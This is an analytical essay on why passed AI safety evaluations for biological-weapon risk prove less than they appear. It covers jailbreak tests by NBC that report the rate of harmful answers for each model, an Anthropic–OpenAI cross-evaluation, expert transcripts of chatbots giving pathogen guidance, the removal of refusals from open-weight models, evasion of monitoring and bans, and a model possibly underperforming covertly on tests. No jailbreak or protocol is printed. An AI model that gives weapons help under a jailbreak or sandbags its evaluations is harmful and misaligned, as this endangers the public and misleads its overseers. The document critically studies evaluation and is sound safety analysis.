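OpenAI's main argument is that a weaker copy of a safe model should also be safe. If OpenAI has found that a model is below High, a version it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from that model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

The argument works well for compression, which usually makes a model less capable. It is weaker for fine-tuning, which can improve a model in one subject without changing its general scores. A version trained on biology papers could get better at laboratory troubleshooting without scoring higher on a math test. OpenAI's exception covers this case only if someone suspects the improvement.

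The exemption doesn't apply when the original model is High. OpenAI can then give the smaller model the same safeguards without first proving that it needs them. It did this in effect with GPT-6 Sol, which it treats as High although one of its scores fell just below the threshold. If a small model keeps all the safeguards of a High model, skipping some of the tests for High does little harm, because a worse result would not lead to more safeguards. The tests matter much more if OpenAI wants to relax the safeguards, or if the model might be approaching Critical.

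OpenAI also argues that it releases models too often to study each one in depth. In the 2025 framework, it said that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less new training, so it needed automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies to validate them. The Decoder noted that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

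Time pressure is a strong reason not to run a laboratory trial for every model, given how long the 2025 trial of novices took. Expert red-teaming is easier to repeat, but few people are qualified to do it.

Time pressure is a weaker reason to skip automated tests. OpenAI had already built the four design tests and run them on GPT-6 Sol, so running them on Luna would have taken some computing and staff time but no new experiments. Luna would probably have scored below the thresholds, as every other model has. The results would have shown whether OpenAI was right to infer Luna's design ability from its troubleshooting scores.

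## What a passed evaluation cannot establish

A model can go through every test and still give dangerous answers after release. In 2025 and 2026, journalists, outside experts and a rival company got such answers from released models. OpenAI's published scores could all be accurate despite these findings, because each test supports a narrower conclusion than its name suggests.

### Refusal scores and the models people use

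NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) reports tests of OpenAI models publicly available that October. The reporters used one jailbreak, which NBC did not publish, and asked about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, among other subjects. They collected hundreds of answers containing instructions.

| Model | Harmful answers in NBC's tests | How people could use it |
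|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 | ChatGPT's main model |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% | ChatGPT's fallback after a user reaches a message limit |
| o4-mini | 93% | An older option in ChatGPT |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 97.2% (243 of 250) | Free download |

GPT-5 refused 20 times in a row, which is encouraging, but 20 is a small sample. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

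The result for GPT-5-mini matters because ChatGPT users don't always get the model they think they are using. At the time, free users moved to GPT-5-mini after 10 messages in five hours, and paying Plus users after 160 messages in three hours. If a free user sent 40 messages in five hours, OpenAI's main safety results for GPT-5 would apply only to the first 10 answers, because the other 30 would come from GPT-5-mini.

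OpenAI said that o4-mini passed its "most rigorous safety program" before its release in April 2025. According to the website Moneyoval, OpenAI also tested a monitor running alongside o3 and o4-mini, which blocked 98.7% of risky prompts about biological and chemical threats. A model giving harmful answers 93% of the time seems at first hard to reconcile with that protection.

OpenAI's figure measures the monitor, while NBC's measures whatever combination of model and safeguards its reporters reached. NBC doesn't specify whether they used ChatGPT or OpenAI's interface for developers. *Incident 1238* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, describes the tests as normal usage. The monitor covered only biology and chemistry, but NBC also asked about other subjects. OpenAI acknowledged that people could get around the monitor by rephrasing a blocked request.

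Averages can also hide a jailbreak that nearly always works. A model that resists 199 of 200 jailbreaks every time, but fails against the last one 93% of the time, would still score about 99.5%.

NBC's rates aren't typical either, because NBC measured them with a jailbreak it already knew worked. When its reporters tried the same jailbreak on the latest versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, all declined to help with weapons. Those models may have been more robust, or the jailbreak may have been better suited to OpenAI's models.

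OpenAI told NBC that such requests break its usage policies, that it might ban a user who made them repeatedly, and that it constantly refines its models. It also runs challenges in which outsiders report weaknesses. NBC submitted its findings after one such call for reports in August, but the jailbreak still seemed to work on several models when NBC published its article.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

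In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests. A helpful-only version of Claude played the user in about 1,000 simulated conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Another copy of Claude scored the answers, usually with no indication of which model had written them.

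GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often went along with clearly harmful requests, including for help with improvised bombs and terrorist attacks, and usually gave detailed advice. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious. One of Anthropic's two misuse scores covered mass violence, including chemical and biological weapons, but the examples Bowman and colleagues list don't include instructions for a biological weapon.

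Readers can't compare GPT-4.1's behaviour with its pre-release test results, because OpenAI reportedly published no system card for it. Even with a card, the comparison would have been rough. Anthropic's conversations were much longer than those in an ordinary refusal test, took place under conditions that encouraged compliance, and started from a set of 250 prompts. Bowman and colleagues call the set fairly arbitrary and warn that the scores are useful only for comparing models with each other. Both companies also relaxed some safeguards outside the model for the tests, so a user of the finished product might not have got the same answers.

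In its report on the exercise, OpenAI (2025) likewise describes the tests as deliberately difficult and not directly representative of how models misbehave in real use. It also reports that GPT-5, released after the tests, cooperated much less with misuse, partly because of safe-completion training. NBC's results for the main GPT-5 model fit that claim, but those for GPT-5-mini don't.

OpenAI's tests of Claude show how much a jailbreak score depends on the choice of jailbreaks. The Claude 4 models did less well than o3 and o4-mini. Two months later, NBC reported that its own jailbreak worked on o4-mini 93% of the time, while the latest Claude declined. The order of the two companies' models had reversed, though the versions of Claude may have differed. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, Claude also appeared to do worse than o3 until OpenAI corrected for the automatic grader's mistakes.

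### Experts' transcripts and real users

In April 2026, The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* described more than a dozen conversations with chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, that experts had shared with the newspaper. In one, a scientist asked a Google research tool for a protocol for a virus that had once caused a pandemic and received an 8,000-word answer. He thought it contained errors but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions.

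Another conversation shows why refusals are hard to grade. ChatGPT declined to model how a biological material would spread, warning that the information would be too easy to misuse, but then modelled the spread of a harmless material anyway. A grader that read only the opening would record a refusal. OpenAI replied that this answer did not "meaningfully increase" anyone's ability to cause harm.

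Google and Anthropic also disputed how dangerous the answers were. Google's biologists judged that the Gemini conversations contained only public, harmless information, and the company said its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. Claude had given a recipe for a toxin aimed at rodents, which Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought a biologist could easily adapt for use against people. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, replied that plausible text is very different from what someone would need to act.

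These disagreements also affect refusal scores. Esvelt, who has advised both Anthropic and OpenAI, wants AI companies to withhold a wider range of biology from everyone except approved users. Some of these answers would pass a refusal test based on the companies' own policies but fail one based on his.

The transcripts show that models, including some open to the public, could give such answers, but not how often they did. The experts chose which conversations to share, and the newspaper gives no count of refusals.

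David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, was testing an unreleased chatbot for its developer when it described how to make a pathogen resistant to treatment and how to release it. The company added some safeguards, but he considered them insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the chatbot, so readers of the company's reports cannot tell which passage, if any, refers to his work. A developer can red-team a product thoroughly, find a serious problem, and still release a version that the tester considers unsafe.

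The Wall Street Journal's report of July 2026 was about ordinary users. According to Pearl, most of the requests were about poisons and were made in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder says they have continued since then. Outside experts judged some of the answers accurate, and employees said that a high school biology student could have followed some of the step-by-step guides.

A model can have a very good refusal score and still receive hundreds of dangerous requests and answer some of them accurately. Astra, a later and more robust model, gave unsafe answers to only 0.2% of OpenAI's severe biology prompts. At that rate, 100,000 such prompts from users would still produce 200 unsafe answers. The Journal's figure can't be turned into a failure rate, because the accounts of its report don't include how many dangerous requests ChatGPT refused or how many users OpenAI failed to notice.

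### Low capability scores are lower bounds

A high score on a capability test shows that a model can do the task, but a low score shows only that it couldn't do it with the prompts, tools and time it had. OpenAI tried several ways of prompting and equipping Astra but still describes the results as a lower bound on the model's capability. It lists further prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs and different supporting software among the changes that could reveal more capability.

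OpenAI calls its refusal-adjusted scores an upper bound, but the adjustment corrects only for refusals. With better methods, Astra might have correctly answered some of the questions it got wrong, so its true ability could be higher than those scores.

The cybersecurity tests in the Astra card show how much time and settings can matter. In one, Astra needed 29 hours, with up to 64 helper agents, to produce a working attack on a web browser. If the testers had stopped after a day, they would have recorded a failure. In another, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for one kind of security test with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with the settings for vetted defenders. The model was the same, so the low score reflected its restrictions, not its skill. OpenAI's helpful-only versions are meant to keep such restrictions from lowering scores in biology tests, but those tests can still stop too early.

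A model may also do better if it gets several tries. Astra's raw score on ProtocolQA, the test of errors in published laboratory procedures, was 41%, below the threshold of 54%. If a user could ask each question twice and recognise a correct answer, and if the two attempts were independent, the score would rise to 66%:

1 − (1 − 0.4136)² ≈ 0.66

The real gain would be smaller, because a model tends to miss the same questions each time. A novice would also have more trouble than an expert picking out the right answer.

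Whether a low score is reassuring therefore depends on how far it is below the threshold. If *s* is the measured score, *T* is the threshold and *g* is the most that better methods could add, the model is below the threshold only if

*s* + *g* < *T*

Astra would have to raise its score by 0.072, or about 14%, to reach OpenAI's threshold for Critical on the test of how well altered virus shells package genes. On the coronavirus test, it would need to gain 0.30, or about 67%. The coronavirus result is much harder to overturn, but OpenAI reports both only as below the threshold. The card gives no estimate of *g* for either test.

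Developers use high settings and models that rarely refuse in order to make *g* small, which reduces the uncertainty. Precaution also helps. OpenAI already treats Astra as High, so troubleshooting scores that are too low don't matter at that level. They matter a great deal at the Critical level, because OpenAI relies on low scores to conclude that it doesn't need stronger protection.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, and OpenAI acknowledges that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

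### From correct answers to a working weapon

High scores are also limited evidence of danger. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten answers about biological weapons that NBC News had obtained from gpt-oss-120b. Many individual steps seemed correct, but they appeared to come from different sources, and she thought they were unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions.

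A written procedure can contain an error even when each step is likely to be right. If a procedure has 20 steps and each written step has an independent 95% chance of being right, all 20 will be right only 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 90% per step, the chance is 12%. Steps taken from different procedures may also be correct separately but incompatible with each other, and a grader who marked them one at a time would miss this.

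A user can return to the model when something fails, so one flawed answer doesn't show what they could eventually do. A reviewer can also miss workable answers by reading too few. If one in five of the model's answers were workable, a reviewer who read ten would have about an 11% chance of seeing none.

Someone with correct instructions would also need a laboratory, materials and practical skill. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports that experts responded similarly to the New York Times transcripts, saying that a working weapon would still require specialised knowledge, controlled materials and repeated experiments. The 2025 laboratory trial supports this view, since novices with models were no more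 likely to complete the core tasks than those without, though the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

Materials may be getting easier to obtain for reasons that have little to do with chatbots. The New York Times reports that companies sell synthetic DNA directly to consumers and that scientists can pay private laboratories to do some of their work. Many DNA suppliers screen their orders, but a study in *Science*, which also proposed a fix, found that AI tools could produce thousands of variants of dangerous sequences that the screening software missed. In 2023, after ChatGPT advised him on what to buy, Esvelt put the unassembled components of a pathogen into test tubes, and a colleague took them to a meeting at the White House. His demonstration suggests that an expert can obtain the parts, but it doesn't show that a novice could obtain or assemble them.

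Some of the help in the transcripts had little to do with laboratory work. Jens Kuhn, a specialist in biological weapons, told the newspaper that experienced people often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make the virus. He thought chatbots' advice on logistics could help skilled biologists refine a plan. After a two-day workshop with 25 specialists, OpenAI included "operational assistance" among the main bottlenecks for experts, but none of the ten biology tests in its overview for Astra measures it. A model could therefore do badly on all the laboratory and design tests and still give an expert useful help with the rest of an attack.

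There is little public evidence of how actual attackers have used chatbots. In August 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician and accused him of trying to extract a toxin for a terrorist attack. A lead investigator told the Times that the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and from Google's AI-assisted search. OpenAI replied that, according to public reports, he had looked for information already available online. If that is right, the case shows that a would-be attacker used a chatbot, but not that the chatbot gave him any uplift. Pearl says that in most known cases, a reliable book would probably have helped as much.

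When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, wrote that in 2024 models may have provided only what people could find by searching, but that this was no longer true. Fortune (2025) quotes him as calling the risk "very real", while admitting that OpenAI couldn't be sure what the agent would enable a novice to do.

This makes some of the companies' replies to journalists harder to assess. OpenAI treats high scores on written troubleshooting questions as a reason for strong safeguards, but when someone shows it a troubling answer, it says the answer wouldn't meaningfully help anyone. Both positions can be reasonable, since a single conversation may be harmless even if months of tailored help would not be. But neither OpenAI nor its critics have published a standard for how complete and accurate an answer must be to count as meaningful help. With such a standard,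 outside experts could judge the transcripts and the test answers in the same way.

### Results for one version and the risk from another

Developers test particular versions of a model, but people may use others. According to the Times, Esvelt said Anthropic had changed Claude's filters so it would refuse to discuss a particular threat to agriculture. When the newspaper's reporters asked about the threat, the current model refused, but an older one that was still available went into detail. Sanderford said Anthropic deliberately offers older models because they are less likely to provide harmful information, which may be true on average despite this exception.

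Developers can also change a model without renaming it. OpenAI notes that its comparisons of Astra with earlier models may use later versions of those models than it tested at launch, and that the scores may differ. A score published at launch may therefore describe a version that is no longer available.

The problem is more serious when a developer releases a model's weights. The developer's safeguards outside the model then no longer apply, and Pearl points out that techniques exist for removing the model's tendency to refuse. Once someone has done this, the developer's refusal score no longer describes the model people are using. A good jailbreak score doesn't help either, because users don't need a jailbreak when the model no longer refuses.

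The capability results are more likely to carry over. OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss depended less on refusals than on its finding that the larger model stayed below High even after fine-tuning for misuse. NBC's 97.2% is therefore little evidence about whether OpenAI was right to release the models, because OpenAI had already considered what someone could do with a version that complied. Batalis read answers from the larger model and doubted that they would work, which is a small piece of independent evidence for OpenAI's case.

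But the lower-bound problem is permanent for models with open weights. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the methods and tools of August 2025. People can now combine the same weights with newer software or train them on newer data, and OpenAI can't withdraw the copies or add safeguards to them. If better methods raise the model's ability above the threshold in 2027, the 2025 finding will no longer be a reason for confidence, even though it was accurate at the time.

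Pearl, a journalist, also points out that developers often release the weights of models they have distilled from frontier ones. He guesses that uncensored models could have the abilities of the most worrying models of 2026 in perhaps two years, though he notes that methods for making refusals harder to remove are improving too. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, told NBC that another developer will inevitably release an equally powerful model without such safeguards. OpenAI's tests of its own models can't rule that out.

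### What would show that the other layers work

The companies generally reply to these findings that no single test or refusal has to be perfect. OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated help, so it relies on refusals, blocked answers and bans to create what it calls "meaningful friction". Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can label requests by user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

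The Journal's report partly supports this reply. OpenAI knew about hundreds of users and banned them, so its monitoring caught at least some of the people it was meant to catch. But some had already received step-by-step answers. OpenAI did not alert the authorities, although it told the Journal that it does so when it considers a threat credible. A banned user could also open another account or switch to another company's chatbot.

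How much protection bans provide depends on how often the earlier layers fail. Suppose each harmful request gets a useful answer with probability *s*, and the monitoring leads to a ban after any given request with probability *d*. An attacker will make 1/*d* requests on average before the ban, so the expected number of useful answers is

*s* / *d*

If *d* is 5%, the attacker makes about 20 requests. They can expect 0.04 useful answers if *s* is 0.2%, Astra's failure rate on severe biology prompts, but almost ten if *s* is 49%, GPT-5-mini's rate against NBC's jailbreak. The same monitoring could stop an attacker before they learned anything in the first case but come too late in the second. These estimates hold only if the jailbreak doesn't also make requests harder for the monitor to notice, which would lower *d*.

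OpenAI publishes some evidence on *s* but very little on *d*. Its tests measure how well the misuse classifiers flag difficult conversations, not how many answers a person receives before a ban. SecureBio's test of Astra with its safeguards is closer to what users experience, but it consists of separate requests, while OpenAI's argument is about long campaigns.

A test with planted accounts would give more direct evidence. OpenAI could ask an outside organisation to open ordinary accounts and have people spend several weeks seeking help with a harmless project that the safeguards treat as dangerous. The staff who review suspicious accounts wouldn't know which accounts were part of the test. The organisation would count how many accounts OpenAI caught, how many useful answers each received first, and how many people succeeded again after a ban. If it ran 60 accounts and none got enough help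 to finish the project, the rule of three would put the success rate for attackers of that kind below about 5%.

OpenAI could also have independent experts read a sample of conversations that its systems did not flag, with users' identities removed. The sample should come mostly from conversations about biology and chemistry, because dangerous conversations are so rare that a purely random sample would probably contain none. The findings would help show how many people OpenAI had missed who were like those in the Journal's report. OpenAI could publish the totals from both exercises without revealing which requests had worked.
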